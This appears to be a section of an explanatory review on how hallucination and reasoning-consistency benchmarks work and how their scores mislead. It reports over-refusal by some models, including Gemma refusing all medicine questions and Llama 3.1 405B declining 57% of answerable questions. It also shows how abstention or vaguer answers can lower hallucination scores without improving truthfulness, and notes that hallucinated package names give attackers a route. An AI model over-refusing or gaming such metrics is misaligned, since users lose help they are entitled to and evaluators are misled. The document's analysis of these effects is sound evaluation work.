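Many of the models abstained far more often on invented names than on common concepts. But the three with the lowest hallucination rates in the table also tended to abstain more than the other models on common concepts, so part of their success may be general caution. It is hard to say how much, because some of those abstentions were reasonable. When asked where an abstract idea is located, for example, models often replied that it had no particular place. A cleaner control would use only questions that have answers.

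Jung and Gonen also tested models on rare real concepts, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, abstention rates on invented and rare concepts had a correlation of 0.777, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between invented and common concepts was 0.306. They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare real ones, which would be useful because writing an answer key for thousands of obscure medical terms is slow and expensive.

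However, the correlation is about how often models abstain, not how often they are right. Abstaining is the best reply to a question about an invented disease, but a patient with a rare disease needs a correct answer. An intervention that made a model abstain on both would improve its PhantomBench score but lose it some correct answers about rare diseases. The correlation also doesn't mean the rates are equal. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more on invented items than on obscure real ones.

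Even an abstention can contain a hallucination. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Of those 23, 11 (17.2% of all 64) made at least one claim that was false or described something nonexistent. For example, Mistral 7B replied that the Delta Air train crash was not a widely known accident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in 2017.

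The benchmark counts all 64 replies as successes. If the same share of Llama 3.1 8B's abstentions contained falsehoods, about 23% of its replies would include something false (7.3% plus 17.2% of the remaining 92.7%). This estimate is rough because the sample is small and mixes several models.

### How the choice of names affects the score

HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, includes two sets of invented names. For one, they swapped words among the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, producing 8,000 names such as "Penapis lusitanica". For the other, they used language models to invent 1,950 businesses, events and products. Models often recognize names they generated themselves, so two models generated names and a third combined them. The researchers then used web search to remove names that already existed.

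The score is the *false acceptance rate*, the share of replies that treat the invented thing as real. All 13 models did worse on the swapped names than on the businesses, events and products. GPT-4o, for instance, accepted 66% of the swapped names and 19% of the others. Jung and Gonen ran four of these models on the full PhantomBench set, and the table compares their rates in per cent.

| Model | PhantomBench, meaning questions | HalluLens, swapped names | HalluLens, businesses, events and products |
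|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11 | 64 | 34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25 | 59 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 51 | 95 | 78 |

Qwen 2.5 7B has the lowest rate of the four on PhantomBench but the second highest on both HalluLens sets. The difference may be partly due to how convincing the names are. Jung and Gonen found that models hallucinated somewhat more often about more plausible-looking names, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.2.

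The marking also differs. Jung and Gonen's judge can accept a reply with enough caveats as an abstention, while Bang and colleagues' judge decides whether the model seems to believe that the thing exists. Bang and colleagues give an example of a Claude model expressing uncertainty while still accepting that an invented plant exists. It described the plant as a flowering species native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently provide.

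A model can also have a low hallucination rate without being able to tell real names from invented ones. Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so they got credit for rejecting the invented ones.

In HalluLens, Llama 3.1 accepted an average of 13% of the invented names across both sets at 8 billion parameters, 24% at 70 billion and 7% at 405 billion. Llama 3.3, at 70 billion, accepted 41%. The difference between the two 70-billion models must come from something other than size, probably their training. The same may be true of much of the gap that Jung and Gonen found.

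### Invented software packages

Programmers often install ready-made code, called packages, by name from a public registry such as npm, which serves JavaScript. Testers can check the registry to see whether a package named by a model exists. Hallucinated package names are dangerous because an attacker can register a name that models tend to hallucinate and wait for someone to install it.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests, most of them impossible to satisfy, and 91 similar requests that had a solution. Some of the 270 named a package or software feature that did not exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. The models hallucinated on 54% of the 270 requests and refused 31%. They wrongly refused a solvable request only once in 1,547 attempts.

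Larger models were much better at spotting theoretical impossibilities. The hallucination rate on these was 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters and 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For nonexistent packages and features, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%, probably because a model can reason that an algorithm is impossible but not whether a package has been published. For example, 16 of the 17 models went along with a request to use dotenv-vault-lite, a package that did not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip for it.

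Here too, the results depended on the names. Models caught 86% of misspelled package names but wrote code for 94% of the correctly spelled fictional ones. The hallucination rate was also 21 percentage points higher for prompts that presented the task as routine work than for prompts phrased as questions.

Dasu and colleagues are stricter about caveats than Jung and Gonen are. If a model warns that a package may not exist and then writes code that uses it, Dasu and colleagues count the reply as a hallucination. That makes sense for software, since a hurried developer may copy the code and skip the warning.

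Most of these package requests contain the fictional name, so they don't show how often a model invents packages unprompted. The benchmark has one small category of open tasks for that purpose, and HalluHard's programming questions also test it. A tester could measure it directly by extracting every package name from the generated code and calculating

package hallucination rate = names missing from the registry / all package names in the code

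The baseline and the intervention need to be checked against the same dated copy of the registry. Otherwise, a name that an attacker registers between the two runs would count as invented in the first run and real in the second.

### Inventions in the model's own text

Ordinary prose has no registry to check against. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long answers on subjects such as science, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each entity as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

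Entity hallucination benchmarks include dates and citations among their "entities", and can also count a real name in the wrong place as an error. In the Marlow answer, they would probably flag the birth year of 1862 as well as *The Patient Sky*. Their figures therefore mix entity hallucination with errors of factual accuracy. An obscure but real person could also be counted as a hallucination if the search found nothing.

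The labels contain mistakes. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate check, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 80.6% of them, but it flagged 15.8% of the entities that the researchers had not changed.

Errors at that rate can hide much of an intervention's effect. If *p* is the true share of hallucinated entities, the labelling system will report about

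0.806 × *p* + 0.158 × (1 − *p*)

If an intervention halves the true share, from 20% to 10%, the reported share falls only from 28.8% to 22.3%, a reduction of less than a quarter.

Obeso and colleagues used the labels to train detectors that use a model's internal states to score each token for hallucination during generation. They measured the detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple detector reached 0.87 and a more elaborate one reached 0.90, while methods that rely on the model's uncertainty reached about 0.71.

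A detector with an AUC of 0.90 still makes many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the better detector caught 72% of the hallucinated ones. When the researchers used detectors to withhold doubtful answers on SimpleQA, reducing hallucination meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

Checking for fabricated entities also misses many false statements about real ones. If a model writes that Marlow directed a real observatory that never employed her, both names are real and only the connection between them is false. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit, although their labelling system sometimes marks a whole phrase when it can't attribute the error to one name.

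#### Summaries and images

Entity hallucination benchmarks usually measure the share of names in a summary that do not appear in the source. This score can miss errors about who did what. Suppose a meeting transcript says that Priya will send Tom the budget, and the summary says that Tom will send it to Priya. Both names are in the transcript, so neither counts as a hallucination.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Entity Hallucination Index for Text Summarization* (2026) describes using a score for entity errors as a training reward and reports more faithful and accurate entities in meeting summaries. A model trained to improve such a score will tend to do well on it, so a separate check of whether the summaries correctly state who did what would be stronger evidence.

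Tests for models that describe pictures take both approaches. CHAIR compares the objects mentioned in a caption with a list of those in the picture. Its per-object score is CHAIRᵢ = mentioned objects that are absent / all mentioned objects, and its per-caption score is CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one absent object / all captions. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about objects, such as "Is there a dog in the image?", and the object is present in half of the cases. Accuracy is correct answers / all questions, precision is correct yes answers / all yes answers, recall is correct yes answers / questions where the object is present, and F1 combines precision and recall by the same formula as in LongFact. A model that always answers yes has an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 67%, so testers should also check how often it answers yes. Both benchmarks measure faithfulness to the picture, not whether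 an object exists in the real world.

### Is recognizing names a separate ability?

Research on models' internal states suggests that they have an at least partly distinct mechanism for recognizing names. If so, an intervention could improve that mechanism without making models more accurate about the entities they recognize.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

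Across all four entity types, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity feature. The same happened with *12 Angry Men* and the invented *20 Angry Men*.

The researchers then changed these features while the model was running. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously refused to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

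This kind of activation steering could produce an excellent score on PhantomBench without teaching the model any new facts. The feature tracks whether the model has learned about an entity rather than whether the entity exists, so a real but obscure astronomer could activate it just as an invented one would.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's default response is that it lacks the information to answer. Features for known entities switch off this default, and can do so by mistake when a name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person. This fits Fan and colleagues' suspicion that a few traces of an obscure paper are enough to prompt a guess.

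Some evidence also suggests that recognizing a name differs from being right about it. Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for features that distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The best one in a small Gemma model had an AUC of 0.73, so it was informative but far from reliable. *HalluSAE* (2026) links some internal features to replaced entities and others to wrong numbers, which suggests that the two errors are at least partly distinct inside the model.

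Other results suggest that entity benchmarks may measure something not specific to entities. Obeso and colleagues trained their detectors on entities, yet the detectors also picked out wrong answers to mathematics problems, with an AUC of about 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on unanswerable questions, such as questions about a passage that lacks the answer. It compared each model's scores, just before the reply, for the likeliest answering token and the likeliest abstaining token. Components in earlier layers shifted the scores towards answering, and later components shifted them back, often by too little. On average, the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. If the same components also handle invented names, an intervention on them could change abstention well beyond entity benchmarks.

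A method can make a model start to refuse without changing what it knows. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, shifted the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B so that most of its wrong answers began like refusals. Only about a third were actually refusals, and in the rest the model went on to give an answer. A tester who judged replies by their opening words would greatly overstate the effect.

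Kazei also found that all 147 of the model's unprompted refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended. Nearly all such questions named a year, so the model may have been responding to the date rather than to a gap in its knowledge. Invented names could also act as cues. A model trained to abstain on blends like "entermolecule" might learn to spot odd-looking words but still describe an invented title made of ordinary words, such as *The Patient Sky*.

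## What do reasoning consistency benchmarks measure?

In the Marlow answer, the date of her appointment contradicts the conclusion about the eclipse, so a tester can catch the error by comparing the two statements. But many tests of "reasoning" or "consistency" don't make this comparison. Researchers use these labels for at least four measurements, and a method can improve one without improving the others.

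| Measurement | Score | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer accuracy | Right final answers / all questions | The model says that Marlow was director at the eclipse |
| Answer stability | Pairs of rewordings or runs with the same answer / all pairs | The model answers 1901 to one wording and 1899 to another |
| Step consistency | Contradictory claims / all claims, or invalid steps / all steps | The model writes that Marlow took over in 1901 and that she ran the observatory in 1900 |
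| Answer-step agreement | Answers that fit the stated steps / all answers with visible steps | The model works out that Marlow was not yet director, then answers "yes" |

Final-answer accuracy isn't really a measure of consistency, because it doesn't involve checking the reasoning steps or whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. Papers on interventions often use it in place of the other three measures, perhaps because it is easy to compute.

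### Right answers to multi-step questions

GSM8K and StrategyQA, both from 2021, are two common tests of this kind. Chuang and colleagues, for example, tried DoLa on both.

GSM8K contains about 8,500 primary-school arithmetic word problems, most of which take two to eight steps. The grader extracts the last number from the model's reply and compares it with the answer key. A typical problem might say that a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 and divides the rest equally among 3 friends. Each friend gets (48 − 30) / 3 = 6 rolls. If a model writes that 4 × 12 = 46 and then that 46 − 30 = 18, its two mistakes cancel out, and the grader marks its final answer of 6 as correct.

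StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that don't spell out the steps needed to answer them, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Answering this one requires knowing roughly when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, then comparing the dates. The score is the share of right answers, so random guessing scores about 50%. A model that reasons soundly on 60 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 40 will score about 80%.

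A higher StrategyQA score can come from better facts, better reasoning or luckier guesses. GSM8K isolates reasoning better, since the problems supply nearly all the facts and a random number is rarely right. But neither score measures whether the model's steps were sound, or whether it would give the same answer if asked again.

### The same answer to the same question

To measure answer stability, a tester asks a question several times, either in the same words or in different words with the same meaning.

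Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, did this with 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. All the models are older than those in wide use today. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the answer options. For TruthfulQA they shuffled the worked examples in the prompt, and for Wiki-FACTOR, in which the model picks the true continuation of a passage, they used automatic paraphrases. They defined

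ambiguity = questions whose answer differs between at least two versions of the prompt / all questions

On Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both answered about 35% of the questions correctly. Their accuracy varied little between versions of the prompt, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point. But their ambiguity, the share of questions whose answer changed with the order of the options, was 61% for Llama 2 and 31% for Llama 3. The gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Ganesh and colleagues use the term *prompt multiplicity* for cases where prompts with similar overall accuracy produce different answers to individual questions.

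Ambiguity was lower on TruthfulQA, at 17% to 23% for the largest model in each family, than on Wiki-FACTOR, at around 40%. These figures don't show that TruthfulQA questions produce more stable answers, because the researchers varied each benchmark's prompts differently. They also didn't check that the Wiki-FACTOR paraphrases kept their meaning.

Ambiguity also depends on how many versions of each question the tester tries, because one differing answer makes a question count as ambiguous. If a model departs from its usual answer 5% of the time, its expected ambiguity is about 23% with five versions (1 − 0.95⁵) and about 40% with ten. The baseline and the intervention therefore need the same versions of every question.

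Ganesh and colleagues' measure for individual questions doesn't have this problem:

self-consistency = pairs of prompt versions with the same answer / all pairs

They treat a question as stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. They class stable correct answers as *prompt-agnostic factuality* and stable wrong answers as *prompt-agnostic errors*. They class everything else as *randomness*, even if the model answered correctly with the benchmark's own wording.

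#### Ten rewordings of one question

Suppose a tester asks two models when Edith Marlow became director, using ten different wordings. The correct answer is 1901. The Steady model outputs 1899 every time. The Variable model outputs 1901 seven times, 1899 twice and 1911 once.

| Measure | Steady | Variable |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0/10 = 0% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Ambiguous? | No | Yes |
| Self-consistency | 45/45 = 100% | 22/45 = 49% |
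| Category | Prompt-agnostic error | Randomness |

Ten answers make 45 pairs. For the Variable model, 21 pairs agree on 1901 and one agrees on 1899. The Steady model has a perfect consistency score, although its answers are always wrong.

Consistency alone is not evidence of truth, because a model can repeat an answer for many reasons. It may have learned the right date, a popular myth, or a misprint that several websites copied. Inconsistency does reveal error when a question has only one right answer, because two different answers can't both be right. A model's accuracy across the rewordings therefore can't exceed the share of its most common answer. A tester who knows nothing about Marlow could still work out that the Variable model's maximum accuracy is 70%. The Steady model's maximum is 100%, which rules out no accuracy score.

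Measuring consistency as well as accuracy helps to explain a model's errors and choose a fix. Taking the most common of ten answers would give 1901 for the Variable model but 1899 for the Steady model, which needs better evidence or a correction to what it has learned. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA were of the Steady kind, as expected for a benchmark about myths, while Med-HALT produced much more randomness. Models were consistently right on only about 15% to 20% of the questions in these two benchmarks, although their accuracy was 25% to 30%.

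The distinction also affects tools for detecting hallucinations. Ganesh and colleagues tested four methods that rely on a model's uncertainty, each on three benchmarks. Average detection scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, none of the four methods distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They conclude that such methods detect consistency rather than correctness. This seems slightly too strong, since the scores did differ between right and wrong answers in half the comparisons, but an uncertainty detector would probably not flag the Steady model's answer.

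An intervention can improve a model while making it less consistent, for example when a model that was always wrong on a question becomes sometimes right. When Ganesh and colleagues added retrieval, more answers became consistently right, but many persistent errors also became random ones because different paraphrases of a question retrieved different documents.

#### Getting every version right

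Some researchers avoid rewarding consistent errors by counting only right answers. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of a question's rewordings that a model answers correctly. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and other models checked that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators agreed with those checks on 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined.

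A question is *reliable* if the model gets every wording right, *absent* if it gets every wording wrong, and *brittle* otherwise. For the median model, 55% of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA and between 20% and 24% on GSM8K. The figure was only 6% on SimpleQA because most models got most of the questions wrong in every wording.

Two models with the same average can be useful for different purposes. Suppose one model always answers the same 70 of 100 questions correctly, while another has a 70% chance of being right on any wording of any question. With five wordings of each question:

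| | Right on all five | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Same 70 questions every time | 70% | 70% |
| 70% chance on every question | 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% | 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8% |

Either model has a 70% chance of giving a right answer when asked only once. The first is better if every wording of a question has to get a right answer, as when many customers ask a chatbot the same question. The second may be better for a programmer who can run each attempt and keep one that works.

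Differences between real models are smaller but still substantial. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had average scores within 0.1 percentage points of each other, but Llama 3 was 10 points more likely to get a question right in all of five wordings and 9.3 points less likely to get it right in at least one. On GSM8K, four models with accuracies within 2.8 points of one another differed by up to 11.1 points in their share of reliable questions.

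Faghih and colleagues also checked whether these differences were just random variation between answers to the same prompt. They gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 comparisons, answers to different wordings disagreed about correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the disagreement rate was 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeated answers. A tester who only repeats a prompt will therefore tend to overestimate a model's stability.

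#### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's benchmark of easy questions, which combines rewording with repetition. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that have changes such as new names, a different order of clauses or a rearranged picture. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The variants may have different right answers, so the benchmark tests whether a model gets them all right rather than whether it gives the same answer each time.

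Each model answers every prompt six times. If *c* of the six answers are right, the score for that prompt is the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right. Writing C(n, 4) for the number of ways to choose four items from n,

prompt score = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

family score = product of the four prompt scores

If a model gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right, the family score is only 33%, because three of the prompts score 1 and the other scores C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15. The benchmark's main score is the average over all families.

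| Model | Single answers correct | Average family score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

News reports gave 92.4% as the top score, but GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was 97.8%. Inconsistency does not account for all of the missing 7.6 points. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied between runs. It scored 97.9% for getting at least one of four answers right and 97.5% for getting all four right, so most of its remaining errors are like the Steady model's.

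The benchmark also tests vision more than reasoning. Of the 136 families, 79 include an image, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to misreading an image. They kept only prompts that at least one model in a panel of earlier models had failed, so the scores understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Individual people got 90.8% of the original prompts right. Refusals count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about 4.4 points.

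More reasoning raised the scores of many models. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort, with most of the gain on mathematical and rule-following tasks and very little on vision. Faghih and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU, where switching on the built-in reasoning of Qwen3 models lowered their accuracy by an average of 3 points and their share of reliable questions by 10.9 points. Whether reasoning makes answers more stable seems to depend on the model and the task.

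#### The same questions every day

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots' consistency over time in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked by hand the answers to 22 questions, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact defines a consistent chatbot as one that gives materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

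Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate and reliable, but a handful were clearly inconsistent, including one case where a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer. Chatbots also repeatedly presented outdated information as current and described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

A chatbot could make both of those mistakes every day and still be consistent. If a government changes a benefit rate, a chatbot that keeps giving the old figure for ten weeks is more consistent than one that switches to the new one. Testers who repeat questions over several weeks therefore need an answer key that gives the correct answer for each date. They also can't easily tell why an answer changed. The model may have varied at random, the company may have updated it, or its web search may have found a new page. This makes daily questioning a poor way to isolate the effect of an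 intervention, though it is a good way to find out what the public gets from a chatbot.

### Contradictory and invalid steps

Repeated questions reveal nothing about the quality of the reasoning in any one reply. For that, a grader has to read the steps.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) tested whether several copies of a model, working together, hallucinate less than one copy alone. One of their measures is a contradiction rate. A judge model splits the explanation that accompanies an answer into atomic claims. It takes every possible pair of claims and decides whether both could be true of the same patient during the same hospital stay. If they seem to conflict, it looks again with the patient's notes and the full explanation in view. This second look clears up apparent conflicts, such as two doses of a drug that the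 patient received at different times. Then

contradiction rate = claims that contradict at least one other claim / all claims

Jang and colleagues calculate this rate for each explanation and average the results. For example, if an explanation has 10 claims, and one says that the patient's kidneys are normal while another recommends a lower dose because of kidney damage, the rate is 2/10, or 20%. If three claims mention kidney damage instead of one, the rate is 4/10, or 40%.

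In questions about patients' discharge notes, the rates were low when each model worked alone, ranging from 0.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash to 1.5% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Jang and colleagues then tried a system in which three copies of a model draft answers, three more revise them, and one writes the final version. With this system, GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 0.7% to 0.1%, while Llama's rose to 2.9%.

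These changes are hard to interpret because contradictions are hard to judge. Two human annotators agreed on only 72% of 100 pairs, a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. When true contradictions are this rare, occasional false alarms could account for much of the measured rate. Jang and colleagues advise caution with this measure and note that an explanation can count as contradictory if it considers a diagnosis and then rejects it.

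A low contradiction rate is not evidence that the claims are true. The annotators' instructions include a warning that a false statement is not a contradiction, and that two false statements can be compatible. If a model writes that Marlow was born in 1862 and wrote *The Patient Sky*, both claims are false, but they are compatible. Checking claims against a source can't replace the contradiction test either. In 145 of the 1,265 contradictions that the judge found, each claim looked faithful to the notes when read alone.

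Testers should count the contradictions a method introduces as well as the ones it removes. When Jang and colleagues showed models their contradictory claims and had them answer again, every model removed most of those contradictions. But the models also introduced new ones, and none showed a clear net improvement.

#### The UIPCA scheme

Steps can also be invalid without contradicting each other, as when "therefore" links Marlow's birth in 1864 to her appointment in 1901. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, proposes recording such errors alongside others in a format called UIPCA, named after its five fields. The grader marks each field 1 if the evidence confirms a failure, 0 if it rules one out, and "unknown" if it does neither.

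The table applies the scheme to two cases from the survey and to the original Marlow answer.

| Field | Failure | Remainder problem | Number puzzle | Marlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | The model relies on an unsupported premise | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| I | The model draws an invalid inference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P | A later step depends on a confirmed error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | The answer contradicts the visible steps | 0 | 1 | 1 |
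| A | The model breaks a fixed rule about when to answer, check or abstain | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In the remainder problem, the model has to find the remainder when 1,024 is divided by 33. The correct value is 1, but the model writes 29. It gets three more remainders wrong and uses them in later multiplications, so I and P are both 1. The final answer is wrong but agrees with the faulty working, so C is 0.

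The task in the number puzzle is to find which combinations of the three statements are enough to identify a number. The model correctly derives 43 from statements I and II, and from I and III. It then treats II and III as sufficient too, although each establishes only that the first digit is one more than the second, which is also true of 21 and 32. This inference is invalid, but no later step depends on it. Separately, the model's chosen answer option conflicts with its earlier results, so C is 1.

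In the Marlow answer, U is 1 because the record supports neither the birth year nor the book. No later step uses either, so P is 0. The model's conclusion about the eclipse doesn't follow from the date of her appointment and contradicts it, so I and C are both 1. A is unknown in all three cases because nobody had set a rule for when the model should answer.

A grader who checked only the final answers would mark both the remainder problem and the number puzzle wrong and learn nothing more. The UIPCA records show that the two solutions need different repairs. The remainder problem needs reworking from the first mistake onwards, while the number puzzle mainly needs a check that the chosen option matches the results.

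Separating U from I also shows whether an apparent reasoning failure is really a factual error. Yu and colleagues describe models that had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. Some of the models invented connections and then reasoned correctly about the wrong graph, so teaching them better logic would not help much.

Trained graders apply most of the scheme fairly consistently. Two people from the researchers' laboratory independently coded 48 worked solutions with 334 steps. Their kappa was 0.65 for U, 0.73 for I, 0.86 for P and 1.0 for C, although only four solutions had a C failure. They agreed on the location of the first error in 41 of the 48 solutions. However, they received solutions already divided into steps, and how they are divided affects the coding. Joining a sound step to a faulty one makes the error harder to locate, and treating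 every step as dependent on the one before makes isolated errors look as if they spread.

The "unknown" code matters because many companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. Suppose a tester has 100 replies, 40 of which show full steps, and finds an invalid inference in 10 of those 40. The rate is 25% among the replies with visible steps, but among all 100 it could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. Counting the hidden cases as 0 would give 10%, and an intervention that only hid more steps would then seem to improve reasoning.

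### Answers that do not follow from the steps

UIPCA's C field corresponds to answer-step agreement. A grader reads the steps, works out what answer they lead to, and compares it with the answer that the model gave:

mismatch rate = answers that contradict the visible steps / all answers with enough visible steps to check

The measure needs no answer key, but it can't show that an answer is right. The wrong answer to the remainder problem passes because it matches the wrong working.

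A mismatch between a model's reasoning and its final answer can also reveal ability that final-answer accuracy misses. Kelly and colleagues had an AI judge sort the failures in Humanity's First Exam by cause. In 132 cases, mostly from small, fast models, the model slipped while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, the model reached the right result step by step but then wrote a different final answer.

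Agreement between the steps and the answer doesn't prove that the steps produced the answer. A model may settle on an answer for some other reason and then write a plausible justification that matches it. Yu and colleagues therefore restrict the C field to visible contradictions and treat whether the steps influenced the answer as a separate question that requires an experiment. For example, a tester could take a reply in which the model correctly reasons that Marlow was not yet director at the eclipse, change 1901 to 1899 in the reasoning, and have the model continue from there. If it still answers "no", the date in its reasoning probably had little to do with the answer.

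## How can a hallucination score fall without the model becoming more truthful?

A model that declines every question gets a perfect score on any benchmark that counts only errors, such as PhantomBench. An intervention can also improve many of the scores described so far by making a model answer fewer questions or say less in each answer, even if the model is no better at telling what is true.

### Declining more questions

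A simple formula in Huang's review links coverage (the share of questions answered), selective error (the share of those answers that are wrong) and joint error (wrong answers as a share of all questions):

joint error = coverage × selective error

Joint error can therefore fall either because the model's answers are right more often or because it gives fewer of them.

Suppose a baseline model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and 300 incorrectly, and declines to answer the other 200. One intervention makes it withhold half of its answers at random. Another makes it withhold 300 answers, of which 200 are wrong and 100 are right, so it picks out wrong answers better than chance.

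| | Baseline | Random | Discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 250 | 400 |
| Wrong | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Declined | 200 | 600 | 500 |
| Coverage | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Selective error | 37.5% | 37.5% | 20% |
| Joint error | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate, as in AA-Omniscience | 60% | 20% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| Net score | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Random withholding halves joint error and cuts the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly) from 60% to 20%. It looks almost as good as the discerning intervention on the hallucination rate, but selective error stays at 37.5% because random withholding removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn about this effect in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*.

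The net score falls from 20 to 10, which exposes the problem, but only because the baseline is right more often than it is wrong. With 300 right answers and 500 wrong ones, its net score would be −20, and withholding answers at random would raise it to −10. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which a model declines every question and scores 0. That score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in their original test, though even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions.

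Selective error can also mislead, because a model can lower it by answering only the easiest questions. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower joint error (0.05% against 8%), but the second has the higher accuracy (72% against about 5%). Neither score measures how well a model judges when to answer, since the second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about.

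*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a case from HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues. In one test of factual questions, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, but it refused 57% of questions it could have answered from the public record, which researchers call *over-refusal*.

### Saying less

An intervention can also make answers less informative without changing coverage. The answers may get shorter, as the two biographies with 30 and 10 claims showed, or vaguer. "Edith Marlow was born in 1862" is false, but "Edith Marlow was born in the nineteenth century" is true, and a claim-by-claim checker marks it correct. Counting true claims doesn't solve this, because a vague claim counts as much as an exact one. A tester can instead list in advance the facts that a good answer should contain, with the level of detail required, and count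 how many appear.

Saying less is sometimes the right choice. Huang describes a method called conformal factuality, which splits a draft into claims and removes the least reliable ones, using a threshold set on example data. If only a date is doubtful, removing it leaves the user with more information than refusing to answer the whole question. But the method raises precision by design, so the tester also has to measure how much useful content remains.

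Editing a draft can improve its score while changing what it was meant to say. Huang compares two editing systems, EFEC and RARR, that received the same drafts and retrieved evidence. On one set of questions, EFEC raised the attribution score, a human rating of how well the evidence supports each sentence, by 12.9 points, compared with 8.0 for RARR. But EFEC fully preserved the draft's intent in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR.

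#### DoLa on TruthfulQA

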